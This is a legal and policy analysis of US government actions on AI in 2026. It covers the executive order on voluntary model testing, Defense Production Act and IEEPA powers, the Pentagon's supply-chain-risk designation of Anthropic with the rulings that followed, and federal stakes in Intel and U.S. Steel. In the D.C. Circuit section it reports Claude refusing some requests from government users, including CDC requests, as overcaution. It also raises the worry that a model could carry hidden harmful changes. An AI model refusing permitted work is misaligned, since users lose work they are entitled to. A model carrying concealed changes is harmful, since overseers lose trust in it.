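Anthropic's restriction of its Mythos model in April 2026 alarmed Washington, and Trump's officials then changed course, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). On 5 May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already renegotiated similar agreements from 2024, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that all five major American developers were then taking part.

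The White House was also preparing an executive order that would have invited companies to give the government 90 days of early access to their models. Trump abruptly cancelled the signing. The Washington Times (2026) mentions reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks opposed the draft, while OpenAI supported it. Companies reportedly feared that a 90-day wait would delay their products or keep them from sharing models with allied governments for testing. Some people involved wanted a mandatory scheme, but Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured a voluntary one with a 30-day window.

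Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. It is Executive Order 14409, the number given in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, explains the procedure:

1. Officials create a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
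2. A developer may ask the government whether its model qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer may give officials up to 30 days with the model before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and officials choose those partners together.

The 30 days therefore come before the model reaches selected outside organisations, which may be some time before the public can use it.

Biden's order set a public threshold for training compute, which any developer could check against its own plans. Trump's order uses a secret test of a model's abilities, so a developer may need to ask officials whether its model is covered. Testing abilities is a better way to measure danger than the size of a training run, but outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies a secret test consistently.

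The order's legal basis is the president's authority over his own officials. He can tell them to build a test and offer it, just as he can tell government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws. He needs a statute to bind a private company, and this order does not claim to use one. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance scheme. According to King & Spalding, the White House also denied that it was overseeing models, saying that oversight would chill free speech and innovation.

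The detailed framework was voluntary, although oversight had looked set to tighten in July 2026, while officials were drafting it and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were commenting on it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the framework is supposed to cover matters such as confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of companies' intellectual property. On 4 August the White House went through a draft with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reports that the White House did not plan to publish the document.

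On 29 September, the administration announced a further executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

The Commerce Department did use compulsion in June, when it restricted two Anthropic models through export controls. The controls rest on a detailed 2018 statute, so they did not require the company's consent. They cover exports and access by foreigners, and cannot be used as a general licensing system for domestic releases. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing would surely remember that officials had this power.

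### Could a priority order make a company hand over its model?

In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. No court has decided the legal limits of priority orders to AI companies, and those limits probably depend on what an order demands.

An order for access to a model the company already sells would almost certainly be lawful. The act covers services, the company can provide this one, and the order would put the Pentagon ahead of other buyers, as priority orders always have. If computing capacity were short, commercial customers would have to wait.

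A demand for the weights is harder to justify. Government lawyers would point to the act's definition of materials, which includes "products" and related technical information. The company would answer that it sells the use of a model, not the model itself. Commerce Department regulations normally let a supplier refuse a priority order for something it does not supply, or that it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. A company that had already licensed its weights to a cloud provider would be in a weaker position. Commerce could also change the regulations or direct the company to accept the order. The company would then have to rely on the statute, and could argue that forcing it to hand over its most valuable property amounts to requisition, a power that Congress let lapse in 1953. The government would reply that it was paying for a copy and leaving the company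 with the original.

The dispute over terms of use depends on similar details. Suppose a company forbids every customer to use its model for mass surveillance, and the Pentagon orders the model without that condition. The regulations let a supplier refuse a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", provided it treats all its customers alike. The company would argue that its usage policy is such a term, and the Pentagon would argue that the phrase means price and delivery, and that a seller of trucks cannot tell the Army where to drive them. The Pentagon's reading is more natural for trucks than for a service that the company itself operates each time a soldier sends a request. But if the company had already relaxed its policy for some government customers, it would have trouble calling the policy regularly established.

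The most ambitious demand would be for a company to retrain a model to remove its refusals. Two episodes indicate that the government can order something other than a company's standard product. In the 1960s the Pentagon used the act to have chemical companies produce Agent Orange, a herbicide for the war in Vietnam, to military specifications. In March 2020 Trump told officials to use the act to make General Motors build ventilators, which it had not sold before. But the chemical companies already made the ingredients, and General Motors was already preparing to build ventilators with a partner, so neither episode shows that a court would force an unwilling company to design something new. The word "priority" also suggests choosing which work comes first more than deciding what work a company does. The company could add the First Amendment argument against compelled code.

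Even a court order might not produce the model the government wanted, because the engineers could resign. The priority power excludes employment contracts, so the president could not use it to make them stay. That supports Belfield's argument that the government needs the companies' willing help.

A company compelled to supply the government can also be left with the cost of lawsuits over its product. Vietnam veterans sued the manufacturers of Agent Orange, and the manufacturers settled. In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to reimburse two of those manufacturers. An AI company forced to supply a model for a use it considered unsafe would want an explicit promise of compensation first.

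Courts would probably enforce an order for existing services and refuse to enforce one for retraining. They could rule for either side on orders covering model weights or terms of use. A president might still get much of what he wanted by threatening an order, since a company may prefer a negotiated contract to months of litigation against the government, a large customer.

### Emergency economic powers

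Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then investigate, regulate, block or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Presidents use these powers mainly for sanctions. The president can renew the emergency himself every year, and Congress can end it only by passing a resolution that he can veto. IEEPA therefore gives him the advantage of acting first. The Defense Production Act gives him less of this advantage because it expires unless Congress renews it.

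Biden's 2023 order relied on IEEPA as well as the DPA. It directed Commerce to write rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreigners who rented computers to train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. IEEPA suited this purpose because both the customers and the threat were foreign. It could also support a ban on selling AI services to companies in a hostile country.

Using IEEPA to control an American AI company's dealings with Americans would be much harder. Government lawyers might argue that foreigners who own shares in the company, as the Japanese investor SoftBank does in OpenAI, have an interest in its property. But that theory would let a president control most large American companies, since nearly all have foreign shareholders. Shareholders also do not normally own a company's assets. IEEPA is also of limited use for taking property outright. A 2001 amendment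 lets the president confiscate foreign property, but not American property, in connection with armed hostilities or an attack on the United States.

Even a case with a real foreign connection would face the exemptions for personal communications and informational materials that defeated Trump's TikTok order in 2020. A chatbot's answers look rather like informational materials. It is less certain that a model's weights qualify, for much the same reasons that lawyers disagree about whether weights are speech.

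### The major questions doctrine and the tariff ruling

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorisation from Congress before accepting that a statute grants a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from using a little-used section of an old law to move power generation away from coal. In 2023 the Court relied partly on the doctrine to reject President Biden's cancellation of about $430 billion in student debt, although he had cited an emergency law. Judges are especially suspicious when officials find a new power in an old statute or when Congress has declined to grant that power.

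Courts can also use this kind of reasoning to block contract conditions. In 2021 Biden required federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid, citing a 1949 law on government purchasing. Several appeals courts upheld orders blocking the requirement, partly because it reached far beyond ordinary purchasing. A president who tried to regulate the whole AI industry through federal contracts might meet the same objection, even though a company can refuse a contract.

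In February 2026, the tariff ruling in *Learning Resources* applied these ideas to IEEPA. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the statute's long list of powers did not include tariffs or duties, that no earlier president had used it to impose them, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax.

Only three of the six justices in the majority (Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett) relied on the major questions doctrine, which they thought applied even to emergencies and foreign affairs. The other three, Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought ordinary interpretation was enough to decide the case. Brett Kavanaugh, joined in dissent by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. A president who defended an AI order as a response to a foreign threat might have three sympathetic justices and need two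 more. The foreign-affairs argument would be much weaker if the order mainly controlled what American companies offered to Americans.

The ruling left intact IEEPA's express power to prohibit foreign transactions. Kavanaugh pointed out the odd result that a president could ban all imports from a country but could not charge a dollar on them. By the same reasoning, a president could not use IEEPA to tax foreign customers of American AI models but might be able to cut them off entirely.

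The major questions doctrine would matter most if a president tried to use the DPA to create a licensing system. He might order every developer to submit its models for approval, on the theory that he was allocating a scarce resource. The act does not mention approving products, and Congress has debated AI licensing without enacting it, so a court would very probably require clearer authorization. A demand for reports is much safer legally because section 705 expressly authorizes it. An order to one company is harder to classify. The contract might be worth only a few hundred million dollars, which is small for a major question, but a ruling for the government could let any president decide how privately built models behave.

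## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its AI model, Claude. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon relied on its power as a customer instead. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon told its contractors to stop doing business with the company. A judge in California blocked those orders, but an appeals court in Washington, D.C., later let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

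### The demand for "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026) describes what followed, mostly from facts that neither side disputed. By the summer of 2025, Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system could pick a target and attack it on its own.

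In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. Officials asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two of the restrictions. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, and that a mistake could be very grave. He also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A better model could remove the first reason. The second is harder for a supplier to defend, because Congress normally decides what surveillance is lawful. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move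 to another supplier.

The Pentagon had a reasonable case for refusing these terms. No buyer has to accept a seller's limits, and voters can hold a president responsible for military decisions but not a software company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said that operational control belonged to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer who has to call a supplier during an operation has a serious problem, even if the supplier nearly always agrees. This argument justifies buying a different model, but it does not explain why the Treasury should stop using Claude too.

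### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work on security grounds and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a security risk and the second that the military needed it.

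Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, shortly before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

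A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude to answer its customers' emails. Lin called the ban a secondary boycott because it punished third parties for dealing with the company.

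Agencies obeyed the orders within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform, and a State Department official told colleagues to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that if the orders stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and that its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars.

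Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. According to CGTN, it was the first time the government had publicly designated an American company. Anthropic received the designation the next day. That morning Michael, who had just described Anthropic in a memo as a "hostile party", emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

### Two statutes and two courts

The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the Pentagon relied on two statutes, and that legal challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic therefore filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

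| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 (2011) | 41 U.S.C. 4713 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What officials can do | Exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts, and from subcontracts for that agency's work |
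| Main safeguard | Officials explain to Congress why milder measures would not work | The supplier gets notice and a chance to respond, in advance unless the need is urgent |
| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Outcome by early December 2026 | Unlawful designation | Lawful exclusion |

Congress passed the older law because it worried that a global industry might supply the military with counterfeit parts or malicious code. The Pentagon's instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, describes the 2018 act as rarely used and points out that the Pentagon could have wound down its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary purchasing procedures.

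### Judge Lin's ruling, claim by claim

On 26 March, 27 days after Trump's post, Lin temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252. In her final ruling on 27 August, Anthropic won three of its five claims completely, won a fourth against most of the agencies involved and lost the fifth.

**Retaliation for speech.** The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for what they say, even by withholding business that the government had no duty to give them. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same actions even if Anthropic had not spoken.

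Lin found that Amodei's essays, interviews and statements concerned the limits of military AI, a public question, even though they also concerned a contract. Evidence of the motive included Hegseth's accusation that the company had shown "a master class in arrogance", Trump's description of it as "radical left" and "woke", and Michael's statement in a memo that its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" was one reason the risk had grown.

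The government replied that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused quietly. The ultimatum supports this, since Hegseth had threatened to designate the company over the contract clause and implied that accepting the clause would end the matter. Lin answered that the government now said it feared secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed, so accepting the clause would not have protected Anthropic. That answer seems weak because it relies on what lawyers argued months later. Her point about the scale of the punishment is much more convincing, since a quiet refusal might have led the Pentagon to drop Claude but would hardly have led the government to impose a permanent ban across all agencies and a boycott by private companies.

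When the government acts as an employer or a customer, courts usually give it more freedom and weigh its practical needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held that this more lenient test did not apply, because the boycott went far beyond the government's own contracts. She added that Anthropic would have won under it too. At the hearing, the government's lawyer declined to say whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

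**Due process.** The Fifth Amendment requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it deprives someone of liberty or property. Damage to reputation alone does not count as such a deprivation, but the label also changed Anthropic's legal status, because the company could no longer compete for federal work. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had applied the same rule to Hesai, a company the Pentagon had put on a public list of Chinese military companies. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before hearing from Anthropic.

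A hearing might have made a difference, because the Pentagon had misunderstood the technology. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government did not contradict Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The Pentagon must test and approve a new version before it replaces the old one.

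The government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead hide something harmful in a future version. This is a more serious worry, since nobody can fully inspect how a model works and tests can miss problems. But it applies to every AI supplier. The only difference was that the government trusted Anthropic less, and it conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

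**Administrative law.** Agencies must act within their statutes, follow the required procedure and give genuine reasons. Lin found that Hegseth had failed on each count:

- No statute authorised the boycott. The government admitted this, and asked her to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote.
- Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252, which covers hidden acts by an adversary. A company that argues openly about contract terms is not committing sabotage.
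- Hegseth stated that milder measures would not work but never explained why. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.
- The official reasons looked like a pretext. Michael finished his four-page memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

A related law forbids agencies from imposing penalties without legal authority. Anthropic won its claim under this law against nine agencies, including the Pentagon, the Treasury and the State Department. It lost against five others, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the records did not show that those agencies had made a final decision.

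**Separation of powers.** Anthropic also argued that neither Congress nor the Constitution gave Trump authority to ban a company from all federal business. It relied on *Youngstown*, the case Truman lost over seizing the steel mills. Lin rejected this argument in about a page. The company had mentioned four purchasing statutes in passing but had not sued under any of them, and the Supreme Court held in 1994 that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. Anthropic also had not shown that Trump had clearly exceeded whatever constitutional power he has over the agencies he runs.

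### Why losing the *Youngstown* claim matters

A victory under *Youngstown* would have limited what any president can do without Congress, whatever his reasons. The constitutional claims Anthropic did win depend on what these officials wrote and how quickly they acted. A future president could have the right official prepare a security assessment, give the company a few weeks to respond, say nothing about its politics and then tell every agency to stop using its models. Lin's findings on retaliation and due process would do little to help that company. Her reading of section 3252 would still help, because it does not depend on motive, but it limits the use of only that statute.

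Proper procedure is still useful because it takes time, creates a record that a judge can examine, and gives the company a chance to correct mistakes like Michael's. Having to explain in writing why no milder measure would work may also lead an official to find one that would. These requirements make a ban slower and more careful, but they don't prevent the president from imposing one.

*Youngstown* was hard to apply to this dispute. Truman took control of other people's steel mills, while Trump told his own officials what not to buy, and the Supreme Court has given the government wide freedom to choose its suppliers since at least 1940. The boycott was more like Truman's seizure because it directed how private companies ran their own businesses, but Lin could strike it down on the simpler ground that no statute allowed it. *Youngstown* did help Anthropic in one way, since Trump was not a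 defendant and Lin cited the case to show that a court can stop officials from carrying out a president's unlawful order.

Her ruling leaves the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and to buy from other companies. She refused to delay the ruling for even a week, noting that the government had obeyed her earlier order for five months and could not point to any harm.

### The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion

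Anthropic did much worse in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the exclusion under section 4713 while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the danger of courts managing military purchasing during an armed conflict. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

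Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote that officials had "ample support" for finding a risk that the 2018 act covers. Anthropic trains limits into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an ongoing overseas military operation. The Pentagon therefore could not be sure that Claude would perform "as needed and intended".

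Lin had considered what seem to be the same events and judged them unimportant. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude. It refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the military case, an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about how the military was using Claude. Amodei then confirmed to the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

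The judges reached different conclusions partly because they addressed different questions. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic was likely to sabotage its own product, while Katsas asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably doubt that Claude would do what it needed. The Pentagon has good reason for that doubt, since a model whose values were chosen by its maker may well refuse an order at a bad moment. It is much less clear whether Congress meant section 4713 to cover that kind of doubt.

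The 2018 act's wording partly supports the majority. It refers to "any person" where the older law refers to "an adversary", so the government need not show that a supplier is an enemy. But the phrase "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage and malicious functions, and judges often interpret such a phrase in light of the words before it. A model that declines a task because its maker openly trained it to do so is working as designed. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) objects that contractors no longer know what might count as a risk.

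The majority also rejected the two constitutional arguments that had succeeded in California. On due process, Katsas found it enough that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, and had then let the company contest them. On speech, he found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company rejected an essential contract term, not because it supported stricter regulation of AI. That explanation is plausible for the exclusion alone, but it would not adequately explain the government-wide ban and the boycott, which were not before his court.

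Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Unlike the majority, she did not think Anthropic fell within the act's definition of a supply chain risk. (The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarises her view as the opposite, apparently by mistake.) She had already criticised Hegseth's decision sharply at the hearing in May. As Ars Technica's *Trump-appointed judges refuse to block Trump blacklisting of Anthropic AI tech* (2026) notes, Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the disagreement did not follow party lines. Trump had appointed Katsas and Rao, and both had worked in his first administration.

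### The appeals

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the panel's decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. Anthropic also argued that the decision conflicts with Lin's, and that Hegseth had skipped the advance notice Congress required. The act lets officials delay notice for an urgent security reason, so the dispute over notice is about whether there was one. It is hard to see an emergency in a contract negotiation that had lasted for months, particularly when the government planned to keep using Claude for up to six more months.

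Appeals courts seldom grant requests for a rehearing by the full court. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, nevertheless expects the full court to take the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed panel decisions for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample for a forecast, but the split between the judges and the importance of the question make a rehearing more likely than usual. The case was still open in mid-November.

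The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. It did not ask for an emergency suspension, and both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. The two appeals courts could disagree about much the same conduct, which would give the Supreme Court a reason to review the dispute.

### Who took sides

Anthropic's supporters were unusually varied. In the D.C. Circuit they included:

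- civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression
- the libertarian Cato Institute
- retired senior officers, former service secretaries and the former defence secretary Leon Panetta
- 149 former judges
- Catholic moral theologians
- trade associations for the technology industry
- employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity

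The court's opinion lists only one supporter of the government, Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. The coalition supporting Anthropic resembled the one that opposed controls on encryption, but also included military men and women. Employees of rival companies had an obvious reason to join, because their own employers could face the same treatment. Yet the coalition lost in the court where it had the most members. The Pentagon had more support outside court. Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, defended the principle that the military need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations.

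Congress played a small part in the case. Section 3252 requires the Pentagon to tell the relevant committees which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that left this out. Congress did not ask for the explanation, and the government's lawyers then suggested that the omission had done no harm. Lin disagreed, because nobody could know what legislators would have done with a proper account. Congress wrote this safeguard for its own benefit, and it depends on somebody in Congress wanting to use it, but in this case the courts enforced it.

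### The government still wanted the models

In April, while the litigation continued, Anthropic announced Mythos, the model whose hacking abilities alarmed Washington. The company briefed senior officials before letting outsiders use it, and later gave government partners access. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together on it. The Pentagon had just told the courts that it could not trust Anthropic's models, but Lin cited news reports that one of its agencies, the National Security Agency, was already deploying Mythos, as was NASA.

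Lin treated this as evidence that officials had never really feared sabotage. A more charitable explanation is that a government can use a model to find flaws in its own software, where people check the results, and still not want it used in weapons. But that is an argument for deciding use by use, and it fits badly with a ban on every Anthropic product and even worse with a boycott. Anthropic also gained bargaining power as its models improved, because the government had more to lose by refusing them. Officials who had sworn never to deal with the company again were talking to it within two months.

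### What purchasing power can and cannot do

The two rulings together divide the government's purchasing power roughly where its own supply chain ends. The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose an AI company earns $20 billion a year, including:

- $0.2 billion from the Pentagon
- $0.8 billion from contractors' work for the Pentagon
- $1 billion from other federal agencies
- $6 billion from the same contractors' other business

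Excluding the company from military supply would cost it the first two amounts, or $1 billion (5 percent of its revenue). Orders like those of 27 February would cost it all four, or $8 billion (40 percent). The courts have so far allowed the exclusion from military supply and blocked the other measures. A company can probably defy its customer if doing so costs 5 percent of its revenue, but its shareholders would probably insist that it give in if the cost were 40 percent.

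In practice, some contractors may drop Claude out of caution, without being ordered to. The Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a legal summary. The department even accepted that the designation under section 3252 would not stop them from using Claude as a general tool for writing military software. Yet after the September decision, lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products altogether. A firm that earns most of its money from the Pentagon may not want to keep two sets of software and prove which one it used for what.

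The Pentagon's purchasing power also had more effect on the rest of the industry than on Anthropic. Anthropic never accepted the clause, but Hegseth's January instruction covered every AI contract the Pentagon signs, and OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military within hours of the break. The Pentagon did not need Congress for any of this. It used its power to press a developer to remove safety limits, whereas most proposals for controlling AI would add them.

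Other agencies can also use Section 4713, so a president who wanted to rebuild the government-wide ban could ask each agency head for a separate written finding of risk. Every finding would need its own reasons, and a civilian agency would have trouble explaining why a chatbot it uses to draft letters threatens national security. But Congress sent all challenges under that section to the D.C. Circuit, where the September decision is binding unless the full court or the Supreme Court overturns it.

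## Government shareholdings in technology companies, 2025–2026

While the Pentagon was using its power as a customer against Anthropic, other parts of the Trump administration were taking government stakes in dozens of companies. Republicans have traditionally opposed state ownership more firmly than almost any other government intervention, so these deals are a good test of whether party ideology limits what the government can own.

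### The Intel stake

Intel was in serious trouble by the summer of 2025. It had delayed its new chip factory in Ohio and planned to lay off factory workers in Oregon and Arizona. On 7 August Trump demanded that its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his investments in Chinese companies. Tan visited the White House four days later, and on 22 August Trump announced that the government was taking a 9.9 percent stake in Intel.

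The government paid $20.47 a share for its Intel stake when the market price was $24.80, a total discount of about $1.9 billion. Unpaid CHIPS Act grants covered $5.7 billion of the price, and a programme to make secure chips for the military covered the remaining $3.2 billion. By the end of 2025 the shares were trading well above $30, which gave the government a large paper profit.

Intel also gained from the deal. The Commerce Department sped up the payments and released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from its obligations under the grant (Harrell 2025, *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*). Harrell, a lawyer who worked in the Biden White House, thinks this went against the spirit of the CHIPS Act but probably complied with its wording. Congress had wanted new factories, and the government accepted shares without a public guarantee that Intel would build them.

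The shares gave the government very little formal control. It has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It also received a warrant to buy another 5 percent of the company at a fixed price. The government can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business, so the warrant mainly discourages Intel from selling the factories.

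### The special share in U.S. Steel

The government acquired much more control over U.S. Steel, but almost no ownership. In January 2025, President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying it. Trump allowed the purchase that June, on condition that the government received a free "golden share", a single share with special powers and no claim on profits.

The golden share in U.S. Steel gives the government a permanent veto over certain decisions. The company needs President Trump's consent to move its legal home abroad, reduce the investments Nippon Steel promised or transfer jobs out of the country. Its charter gives these powers to Trump by name while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments afterwards.

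In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned that Trump would use the government's golden share in the company. The government's $8.9 billion holding in Intel gives it no comparable power over Intel's factories.

A golden share in an AI company could let the president veto the release of a model or the transfer of its weights abroad, at no cost to the Treasury. But the company would have to agree, and Nippon Steel agreed only because it needed permission to buy U.S. Steel. OpenAI and Anthropic have both raised money from investors in the Gulf, which might give officials similar leverage, although small passive investments usually fall outside the review that Nippon faced.

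### The legal basis, and why few people could sue

Almost no statute expressly lets the government take shares in private companies. Harrell shows that officials have relied on broad wording in laws written for other purposes. The CHIPS Act allows "financial assistance" to chipmakers, and the law that funded it lets the Commerce Department make "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. To justify the Intel stake, lawyers have to treat buying shares as assistance, a reading Harrell calls expansive but not implausible. For U.S. Steel, the lawyers could cite section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets officials impose any "agreement or condition" that reduces the security risk of a foreign purchase.

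The Pentagon probably used another part of the same act, Title III, for a deal that could give it 15 percent of the mining company MP Materials. Title III lets the president support production "without regard to the limitations of existing law", provided he spends only money Congress has appropriated.

A majority stake would be harder to justify. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 requires an agency to have specific authority from Congress to acquire a corporation "to act as an agency". The government can plausibly say that a company in which it holds 9.9 percent does not act as an agency, but it would struggle to say this about an AI company if it owned 51 percent and directed the company's research.

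A company that has accepted the government as a shareholder is unlikely to make these arguments in court, even if it agreed under pressure. Harrell thinks a competitor, or a company that lost a grant because it refused to hand over shares, might sue, but they would face procedural obstacles. Existing shareholders, whose stakes shrink when the company issues new shares, would also face procedural obstacles.

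The rescue of the insurer AIG shows how hard it is for shareholders to challenge a government stake in court. In 2008 the Federal Reserve demanded almost 80 percent of AIG in return for a loan. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no authority to take the shares, but awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. In 2017 an appeals court threw out the claim, ruling that it belonged to AIG, whose board had decided not to sue.

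### The rescues of 2008 and 2009

Since the 1950s, the government had usually taken shares only during emergencies and sold them afterwards. The largest rescue began in October 2008, when Congress authorised $700 billion to stop the banking system from collapsing. The House rejected the first bill by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. Four days later, the House passed a revised bill by 263 to 171. Most House Republicans voted against both versions.

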